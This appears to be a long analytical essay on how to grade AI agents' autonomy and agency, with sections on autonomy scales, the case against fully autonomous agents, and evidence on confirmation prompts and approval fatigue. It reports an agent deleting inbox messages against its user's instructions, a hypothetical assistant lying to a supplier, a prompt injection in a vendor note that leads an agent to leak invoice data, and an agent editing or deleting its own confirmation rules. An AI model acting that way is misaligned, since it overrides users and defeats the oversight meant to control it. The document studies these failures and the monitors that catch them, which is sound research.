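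| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Limited physical effects, substantial effects through people, or near-full control of a simulation | A complex goal, broken into subgoals and pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Substantial physical effects, or near-full control through people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
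| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Near-full control of a physical environment | All of the above, and goals of its own making | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it acts in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the combinations as a matrix, but a sum reproduces it:

E = impact + environment

The matrix gives 1 point for limited impact, 2 for substantial impact and 3 for near-full control. A simulated environment adds 0, a "mediated" one (where effects on the world pass through people) adds 1, and a physical one adds 2. A system that only observes scores 0 in every environment. A robot with limited physical effects scores 1 + 2 = 3, the same as a program with near-full control of a simulated world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a rough guide whose weights may need adjusting.

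One proposal is to measure impact by "empowerment", a number between 0 and 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. A value below 0.33 would count as limited impact, and a value of 0.67 or more as near-full control. But an action can affect things people care about without much changing what the agent later senses. For example, a single payment to the wrong account might barely affect an assistant's later inputs.

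They also admit that generality does not appear explicitly in all seven definitions. They include it because regulators need to know how broad a system is to forecast its impact. That is a good reason to record generality, but it doesn't show that a broader system is more of an agent.

### Grades for the email assistants and a coding agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded the first four systems below. The other grades apply their definitions by analogy, and another reader could reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

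| System | A | E | GC | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Version A: drafts only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Version B: sends after confirmation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Version C: sends without asking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Version D: C with memory and editable instructions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
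| Claude Code, asking for confirmation | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Code, not asking | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

On autonomy, version A gets a 2 because its user has to take over to send each message. Version B does everything except make the critical decision to send. C and D handle ordinary mail from start to finish, but they stay below 5 because their owner can still read the sent folder and withdraw permission.

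Efficacy is harder to grade because none of the three environments fits software that acts directly on other software. In A and B, a person decides whether to send each email, so the environment is mediated. C and D can send email without that decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel associate physical environments with lasting changes that can't easily be reset. Sending an email is such a change, so it seems fair to treat it like a physical effect. All four assistants have limited impact because they can do little besides handle mail.

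Goal complexity is the same for all four because they run on the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, already scored a 4, and arranging a delivery without conceding on price requires balancing subgoals. The closest precedent for generality is the Waymo car, which scores a 2 for the set of tasks that driving requires. The model could do far more than correspondence, but the scaffold provides only mail and calendar tools.

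*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used systems, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a computer, which gives them more impact than an email assistant, and they typically ask for confirmation before sensitive steps. The index classifies Claude Code as general-purpose because it can do many other kinds of work through code. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, points out that users can also configure Claude Code to carry out many steps from a single prompt, which is why it has two rows.

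A product's degree of agency can vary with how it is used. Staufer and colleagues warn that the same ChatGPT window can answer a question or act on websites, and that users may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences.

### Memory, learning and confirmation

Versions C and D have identical grades, although D keeps notes and can rewrite its own instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place memory under goal complexity because it lets a system pursue a sequence of actions over time. The assistants' model already has a 4 for goal complexity, and a 5 requires a system to generate its own goals without limit, so D's notes don't change its grade. Notes might raise a weaker model's grade from 3 to 4, but its profile would then match that of a stronger model with no memory.

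The other two profiles don't treat memory as a separate dimension either. In Chan and colleagues' list, memory could at most support long-term planning. In Shavit and colleagues' profile, adaptability covers how well a system copes with a surprise, whether or not it remembers it later. Staufer and colleagues record each product's memory as a technical feature but don't use it to decide which systems are agentic enough to include.

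Bent does separate these properties, listing "learning and adaptation" and "temporal coherence" among her five dimensions. Lassiter and Bent describe temporal coherence as the ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found that 13 included a capacity to learn but only Bent's included temporal coherence, although others discuss memory under different names. Temporal coherence does not measure whether the memory is accurate, so if D had stored a false note about a supplier's bank details, it could follow that note and still be perfectly consistent.

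Bent also keeps a yes-or-no test at the bottom of her scale. A system counts as an agent only if its awareness of its environment's state persists between interactions. Only version D qualifies if "interactions" means separate sessions, but all four can if it means exchanges within a session.

None of the three main profiles has a separate dimension for confirmation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include it in autonomy, which they define as the capacity to act without external direction or control. But a system can score 3 for autonomy either because it can't make critical decisions well or because its user insists on approving them. The user could raise the second system to a 4 by changing a setting, but only a better model would help the first. Security specialists separate these issues by assessing a system's tools, its permissions and the checks on its actions individually.

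### Whether the dimensions are independent

The dimensions can vary separately. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but much less generality. However, a single change often affects several grades at once. Removing the confirmation step from version B raises its autonomy, because it now makes the critical decision. It also raises its efficacy, because its messages no longer pass through a person, so the profile counts one change twice. By contrast, giving version A a tool for sending extends its reach but raises only its autonomy.

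*How are AI agents used?* divides these more neatly, attributing autonomy to how people configure a system, and goal complexity to the model, its memory and the amount of text it can take in at once. Neither would then depend on the tools. That seems right for planning but not for achieving a goal, since version A can work out how to settle a delivery date but can't settle it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to increase both autonomy and goal complexity. Among the four systems they graded, none has higher efficacy but lower goal complexity than another, though four hand-picked examples are too few to establish a general link.

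### Adding the grades together

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add the four grades into one score. Adding them would give AlphaGo 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 and the Waymo car 14. That order looks sensible, but the method fails for systems with less balanced grades.

A controller that opens and closes a dam's floodgates by itself pursues one goal and can do nothing else, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give controllers of critical infrastructure as an example of the highest efficacy. By contrast, a very general model could not change anything if it only worked through a sealed archive and nobody read its conclusions.

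- Dam controller: A 4 + E 5 + GC 2 + G 1 = 12
- Sealed model: A 4 + E 0 + GC 4 + G 4 = 12

The controller could flood a town, while the sealed model can't harm anyone until someone reads its conclusions or connects it to something. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wouldn't call the sealed model an agent, because they hold that an agent must be able to influence an environment. A summed score lets a system's generality make up for having no effects at all.

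Multiplying the grades would fix this case, since the sealed model would score 0 and the controller 4 × 5 × 2 × 1 = 40. But version C of the email assistant would score 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96, more than twice the controller's score, even though the controller could flood a town.

A deeper problem is that the grades only rank systems, so the step from 3 to 4 in autonomy may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2 in generality. Relabelling the efficacy grades as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep their order but give the dam controller a total of 23 and the sealed model 12. Any total therefore depends on a choice of weights, and the right weights depend on the purpose. An engineer worried about accidents would give efficacy a large weight, while an economist studying which jobs AI might replace would care more about generality.

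Staufer and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a minimum for each property. To enter their index, a system must have at least intermediate autonomy and make at least three tool calls by itself toward a high-level task. It must also have write access to a computer, choose its own tools, and adapt to new tasks. The sealed model fails because it has no write access, however general it is. These minimums work well for deciding which systems to include, but they don't rank the systems that pass.

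A system can also be dangerous because it scores high on some dimensions of agency and low on others. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook applies eight dimensions to a video recommender trained to maximize viewing time. The recommender pursues its objective effectively and tailors its choices to each user, but it has no body and acts only when a user opens the service. People recognize agents largely by their bodies and by movement they start themselves, so users are less likely to be on guard with a recommender than with a pushy salesman. Crook argues that this mismatch helps explain digital addiction, although the scores are rough estimates and the link rests on philosophical argument, not measurement. If the argument is right, giving the recommender a body and having it start conversations would raise its total agency score but might make it easier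 to resist.

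## Independent decision-making

Most profiles of agency include autonomy, but a system's decisions can be independent of different things, such as the user's involvement, the designer's prior knowledge, outside help, or goals that other people set. *Autonomy for AGI* (Castelfranchi, 2012) treats autonomy as a relation in which a system is autonomous from someone or something, and only with respect to certain matters. An email assistant may be autonomous from its user in how it words a reply but not in what price it accepts. Anyone who claims that an assistant "decides for itself" therefore has to explain what its decisions are independent of.

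### What a decision can be independent of

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user may be a person or another AI agent. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

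Russell and Norvig's dung beetle lacked independence from its designer's prior knowledge. In a commentary published alongside Castelfranchi's, Antonio Chella describes a starfish-shaped robot that has much more of it. The robot moves at random, records how its body responds, and uses the results to build a model of its body. It revises the model after being damaged, so its designers don't have to foresee which part will break.

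Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that everyday talk of autonomy mixes two ideas. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself without help, as when French speakers call someone who can live alone *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region, and in a system it is close to independence from the user.

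A machine's ability to act by itself and the freedom it is given can be out of balance. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Because failure would have been so costly, a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is letting a machine operate freely in a situation beyond its abilities. Self-sufficiency also depends on the situation. A home thermostat needs no help in a living room but would probably fail outdoors in Antarctica.

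Independence from other people's goals is the most demanding of the four. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes executive autonomy, which is some freedom in how to carry out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, define an autonomous agent as one that generates its goals from its motivations. Greed, for example, is a motivation and not a goal because it doesn't specify anything to bring about, but it may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and his co-authors accept that independence from others comes in degrees, but they treat the ability to generate goals as all or nothing.

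An agent can have this kind of autonomy while working for someone else. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) says that an agent adopts another's goal when it takes on that goal because it believes the other has it. A baker, for example, adopts a customer's goal of having bread in order to earn money. Castelfranchi contrasts adopted goals with goals written in from outside, which leave the agent no real choice. The email assistant's goals seem closer to the second kind, since it has no obvious reason of its own to help. Models do refuse some requests, but their developers trained them to do that too.

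However, the origin of a motive doesn't determine whether the resulting goals are the machine's own. Luck and colleagues allow designers to build motivations into a machine, such as a hunger that grows until the machine forms the goal of feeding. The machine then sets goals without its user, though they still depend on its designer's choices. Humans didn't choose to feel hunger either, but we still consider their goals their own.

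An email assistant can have any of these kinds of independence while lacking others:

- Version C, which sends mail without asking, could run on a weak model that misreads contracts. It would be independent of its user's involvement but badly in need of help.
- Version B, which waits for confirmation, could run on a model that gets every delivery date right. It would be self-sufficient but not self-directed, like the rovers.
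- If B also kept notes, it could learn habits of a supplier that its designers knew nothing about, and it would still have to wait for confirmation.
- A version of A that came to want fewer suppliers, and slanted its drafts to that end, would have a goal of its own. It still couldn't send anything. None of the four versions works like this.

### Steps, plans, subgoals and final goals

Independence also depends on how much of a task the system decides. Suppose the user writes, "Get the delivery moved to Thursday without paying more." The system might choose only the next step, such as opening the calendar. It might choose a whole plan, such as checking the calendar, reading the contract, and then writing to the supplier. It might also choose a subgoal the user didn't mention, such as getting the supplier to waive its rescheduling fee. The final goal is the purpose of all these choices, and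 here the user has set it.

The assistant can still surprise its user, because a final goal describes a result but not how to reach it. Castelfranchi's slides list reasoning as one of several sources of goals, through which a planner discovers instrumental goals, which are worth achieving only because they help with something else. To avoid the fee, the assistant might offer the supplier a longer contract, or claim that a competitor has made a better offer. Both actions serve the user's goal, although the user didn't choose them.

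Castelfranchi's account of value also explains why a planner might not reject the lie. A means gets its value from its expected results, and a result counts as a harm only if it frustrates one of the agent's goals. If honesty is not among the assistant's goals and the lie is unlikely to backfire, the planner counts the lie as harmless. The user would have objected, but people rarely list everything they care about when they ask for a change of date. A developer can add honesty to the goals, and trained models usually have some disposition toward it already. That makes such a lie less likely, but the assistant could still violate other preferences the user hasn't stated.

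Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people to judge a more extreme case, in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. Each person read one of three versions. In the first, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks it only to make money, and the system chooses hacking. In the third, the system also chooses the goal of making money, because it has come to seek power and reasons that money would help.

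Average blame, on a scale from 0 to 100, was as follows:

| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose goal and means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants shifted blame to the system once it chose the means, and their judgments barely changed when it also chose the goal. Their ratings of how much each party caused the harm followed the same pattern, with no significant difference between the second and third stories. Because the stories were fictional, the results don't measure how often real systems choose such means. They suggest that developers can't expect people to excuse a system's harmful action because a human set the goal.

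### Three scales

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* for designers who must decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. They argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so designers should consider effects such as workload, complacency and loss of skill. They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They rate each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

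Feng and colleagues ask what role the user has. They imagine a single agent that can browse the web, write documents and run code, and give it a single request, to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They then describe five designs for it, from least to most autonomous:

1. Operator: the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent helps on request, for instance by summarizing a report, and may suggest search queries.
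2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan together and work in parallel. The user can edit the plan directly and take over any of the agent's work.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences. The user can comment or pause the agent, but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it can't continue alone, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
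5. Observer: the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

The third scale comes from Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they grade systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls:

1. Simple processor: the program does the same thing whatever the model produces, such as printing the output.
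2. Router: the model determines which of several prewritten paths the program takes.
3. Tool call: the model picks a function and the values to give it.
4. Multi-step agent: the model determines which step comes next and whether the program continues.
5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and the system runs it.

Version B of the email assistant shows how these scales differ. The table also includes version C and a variant of B that can write and run small programs, perhaps to compare delivery costs. It applies the published definitions to these imaginary systems.

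| System | Automation of the four functions | User's role | Control of program flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | Automatic, except that the user approves each decision to send | Approver (4 of 5) | Multi-step agent (4 of 5) |
| Version C | All four automatic | Between approver and observer | Multi-step agent (4 of 5) |
| Version B that runs its own code | Same as version B | Approver (4 of 5) | Fully autonomous agent (5 of 5) |

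Removing confirmation changes the first two ratings but not the third, because the model controls the loop in both B and C. Adding a tool for running code changes only the third rating. C doesn't quite reach the observer level because its user can still give it new instructions.

Mitchell and colleagues say that their higher levels correspond to less input from the user and less code from the developer, which are separate changes. Their scale mainly measures independence from the developer, who writes less of the program in advance as the levels rise, while Feng and colleagues' scale measures independence from the user. The imaginary research agent can run code in all five designs, so it could be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and at the bottom of Feng and colleagues'.

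### The case against a single ladder

Bradshaw and colleagues regard the idea of levels of autonomy as a myth that has misled engineers. They cite a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. After hearing from several organizations about how definitions of levels could guide new designs, the task force unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems and recommended that the department abandon the debate. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and that each can divide the work between people and machines differently from one moment to the next.

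An email assistant may likewise file newsletters without telling anyone, ask the user which of two suppliers matters more, and hold a contract for approval, all within a minute, so no single level of autonomy describes it. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels aren't always in a clear order, since a machine can be high on self-directedness and low on self-sufficiency. They also think levels encourage designers to divide tasks between people and machines, when many of the hard problems are about how the two work together.

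Splitting the ladder into four, as Parasuraman and colleagues do, answers only part of this objection. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with Kaber, another researcher in the field, that existing models of types and levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems. More detailed ratings are of limited use if they don't predict how people will behave.

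The best argument for defining levels of autonomy is that designers have to choose how much to involve the user. Even with the same model and tools, a developer must decide whether the user will edit the agent's plan, comment on it or only see it. Feng and colleagues raise practical questions for each choice. If the user is a consultant, the developer has to work out when the agent should ask for advice and what the user is in a position to know. If the user is an observer, the design of the off-switch becomes critical. Bradshaw and colleagues would object that levels give designers too little guidance. They are probably right when it comes to building the system, because the label "approver" doesn't specify which actions need approval.

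Much of the Defense Science Board's criticism, though, was about using levels as a roadmap, where each step up is progress. Feng and colleagues also reject that use, and say that more autonomy does not simply make a better agent. Their levels work reasonably well for picking a role for each kind of action, but badly for measuring a whole product.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

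Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and their argument has three main premises:

- The more control people cede to a system, the more risks arise.
- Complete freedom to create and run code could let a system override human control.
- Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, while semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance.

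To support the first premise, they collected statements about AI agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values. Autonomy can both help and harm several of these values. For example, a more autonomous system can save more time, but people may spend that time tracing a chain of errors. For privacy, safety and security, they conclude that risk rises with autonomy. Their reasoning on security is the most specific. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use and can, for instance, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code might open a breach that the developers didn't anticipate.

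They reached this assessment by reasoning and didn't measure how often systems at each level cause harm. Their historical example is also less relevant than it seems. They recount that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and only human cross-checking exposed the error. This is a good reason to keep people involved in launching nuclear weapons, but the computers weren't writing their own code, and acting on their output without a check would have been disastrous even with a system at the bottom of the scale.

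Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separable from the agent's capabilities and environment. If so, the ability to run code doesn't by itself mean that people have ceded control. A coding agent that shows its user every command before running it may well be safer than version C, which can't write code but can send anything to anyone. The risk would then come from combining powerful tools with little supervision, and a scale of program flow measures only part of that.

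Mitchell and colleagues can reply that their definition is narrower than their table. The table counts any system that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include coding agents that companies already sell. The definition adds the words "beyond predefined constraints", and code that runs in a sealed environment, with no network access and a person approving the results, stays within constraints. This reading makes the argument much more plausible, but the argument then depends on whether the constraints hold. Mitchell and colleagues say it can be unclear whether an agent might devise a process that overrides a guardrail.

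The same doubt applies to Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is the developer's choice, which holds only as long as the agent can't undo that choice. If version B's scaffold checks for confirmation in a place the model can't alter, B stays at the approver level however capable its model becomes. If the check is a line in a file that B's code can edit, a better model might get around it, and autonomy would no longer be separate from capability.

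*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) proposes measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", which ties autonomy to capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, the evaluators assign it to the observer level (level 5). Otherwise, they gradually add help from a user until it succeeds, and assign the level that matches the help it needed. This measures self-sufficiency, so an agent built to wait for approval could still count as level 5 if its model were good enough to pass alone, and a new model could raise an agent's level without any change to its design.

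Another example in the essay supports Mitchell and colleagues' position. One agent can earn money by itself, while another can do so only after a user gives a simple approval. Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar. If they are right, a low level of autonomy offers little protection when an agent already has the capability and needs only one click to use it.

The two groups disagree less about benefits than readers might expect from their papers' titles. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in tasks so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse and in closed environments where mistakes can't affect the outside world. An agent in a closed environment acts without user involvement but under firm constraints, so Mitchell and colleagues wouldn't prohibit it under their definition. Mitchell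 and colleagues also consider a more ambitious objection, that artificial general intelligence could help with problems such as climate change and hunger and would by its nature be fully autonomous. They answer that if anyone builds it, people should keep some control. This position is easier to defend if capability is separable from full autonomy, because people would then lose much less by giving up full autonomy.

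The prohibition is therefore most convincing for systems that can change their own limits and that nobody can reliably stop. Writing code is one way for a system to change its limits. Version D of the email assistant counts only as a multi-step agent, since people wrote all of its tools, but it can rewrite its standing instructions. If its rule against accepting higher prices exists only in those instructions, D can delete the rule without writing any code.

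## Acting without user confirmation

Version C of the email assistant sends its replies without confirmation, even if its user reads through the sent folder every evening. Reading replies afterwards is one of several weaker arrangements that can look like confirmation. A good test is what happens if the user does nothing. If she goes to lunch, version B leaves the reply unsent until she comes back, while version C sends it.

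### Authorization, notification and interruption

An action can be authorized without being confirmed, like everything version C sends, or confirmed without being authorized. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Anthropic's Claude browser agent from making purchases or permanent deletions, whatever permissions the user has given. A user who says yes to a purchase has therefore confirmed something the agent still isn't allowed to do. A single prompt can also offer both confirmation and authorization. In the same product, "Allow this action" covers one step, while "Always allow actions on this site" gives standing authorization.

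People can lose track of what they have authorized. According to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, the columnist Jason Aten noticed that Meta's Muse app could read the messages on his Mac, although he thought he had refused access. Meta replied that he must have granted it. In a test version of its operating system, Apple has since added a screen that lists what an app with full disk access can do and requires the user to approve that access. Even a perfectly clear screen provides only authorization, because the user approves access once and the app later determines what to read.

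A notification tells the user about an action but doesn't make the system wait for an answer. A user who can interrupt the system can stop it while it is acting, but only if they are watching and react in time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction worked only if the model followed it, whereas version B's scaffold holds each message whatever the model does.

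Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. The system still acts without confirmation, because the action goes ahead even if the user is away.

### When to ask

A developer who wants confirmation still has to decide when the system should ask for it. Version B asks only before sending. A stricter design would also ask before opening the calendar or searching for the contract, which would give the user more control over details but interrupt them much more often.

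When users approve a whole plan, the system asks them fewer questions, and they can change the approach before work begins. In the older side panel of Anthropic's browser extension, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use and the steps it will take. After approval, it works alone within the plan but still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. However, a plan leaves out whatever nobody knows yet. The step "Ask the supplier for Thursday" doesn't include the wording of the email or what the assistant will offer if the supplier says no.

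Another design requires confirmation only for risky actions. Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, describes a mode that GitHub made generally available for its coding assistant on October 26, 2026. A language model evaluates each request to run a command, reach a file path or open a web address. Requests that it classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the others wait for a person to confirm them. Earlier that year, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) had described screening by risk as the only method claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, and the only one not used in any commercial product. The method depends on the model recognizing which requests are risky.

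Review afterwards happens once the action is done, so it isn't confirmation, but it can replace confirmation where people can undo the result. A programmer can usually undo a change to a file, but the user of version C can't take back an email that a supplier has read.

### What a real confirmation needs

A person's confirmation of an action is useful only if they know what the action will do, have time to consider it, are competent to judge it, and can refuse without serious consequences. Someone can click "approve" when these conditions aren't met.

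*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how a confirmation prompt can be accurate but still omit information the user needs. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing on the screen shows that sending the file would violate the user's original instruction.

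In a test of four kinds of prompt, 80 volunteers each used one kind for 12 decisions. Half of the decisions concerned requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
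| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging the same facts may have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues' results are also consistent with no effect. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

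The better prompts took about twice as long as the shortest one. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day at 33 seconds each spends 55 minutes on them, which few people would do for long. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who said that approving something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

Even when a prompt shows a command in full, the user may not be able to work out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of harm. In 80 cases the users had let everything through automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. One example is the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py". Approving it permits whatever code the script contains, which even an experienced programmer couldn't judge without opening the script.

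The option to refuse also has to be usable. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach. If version B's user rejects an email that offers the supplier more money, the user needs a way to tell the assistant whether to reword the offer or drop it. If the assistant responds to every refusal with a slightly different request for the same thing, many users will eventually say yes.

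### Anthropic's evidence on approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on it. The company published it in August to explain why its coding agent would stop requesting approval for most actions. In auto mode, a second model reviews potentially harmful actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for.

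Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate can't show carelessness unless we also know how many requests deserved refusal. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfectly careful person refuses only those 10 and approves 99%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but on average refuses only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous ones.

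People can reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, even if it is safe. Refusing a plan is also easier, since Anthropic's plan prompt includes an option to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. The 39% therefore shows that users are willing to refuse when they disagree, while the contrast with the other prompts only suggests that they overlook danger there.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to find out whether people stop dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.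 Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

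If these testers had checked every command the reviewer allowed, they would have stopped 6 more, raising the total from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Because the two tended to fail on the same commands, adding a second check helps less than you would expect from its success rate alone.

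It also matters who makes the final decision. If the testers had decided on the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, and had answered as they did in the study, they would have approved 800 of them. They might have been more careful if they had been warned that the reviewer had blocked these commands.

Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that asking people for confirmation less often makes them much stricter, though it tested only a short session. People without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. In one group, a model approved 8 actions by itself and passed the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went too far. The participants approved 46% of those 7. Participants in another group, who decided on all 18 actions themselves, approved 40%.

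### Limits of the evidence

The study is large, with 1,053 testers, and its result is lopsided, but Anthropic was testing its own product to support a decision about that product. The testers were also working outside their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt and knows better what the command would destroy. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people catch nearly everything and others nothing. Unless the position of the planted command was random, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue, such as working faster.

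The study also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, had already measured them. The automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions that Claude Code had attempted for Anthropic's employees, which is low enough to rule out indiscriminate blocking.

In the same write-up, the reviewer did less well on 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorized. It missed 17% of them, or about 9. The sample is small, but some of the cases were included because an employee had refused the action. People working on their own projects therefore do catch overreach, and may catch some that the reviewer would miss. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and calls it "arguably a regression"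 for someone who really examines every action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to keep manual approval.

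Independent studies support the claim that people approve too much, but their figures are not as low as 13.6%. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the shortest prompt stopped 45% of unsafe requests. In Yan's experiment, people who decided every action stopped about 60% of those that went beyond the task. Both experiments were short, and between a third and a half of the requests deserved refusal. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to normal work and gives people less reason to stay alert.

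The experiments also measure different things. One of Yan's seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the participants who decided on every action approved it. They may have found the call helpful, in which case the prompt worked as it should by letting them extend the task. The approvals in a third group are harder to excuse. The agent asked these participants about actions they had earlier said it should never take, and they approved 24 of 56.

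That third group had written its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on each action as it came up, yet they reported feeling just as much in control. A user's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that confirmation is working.

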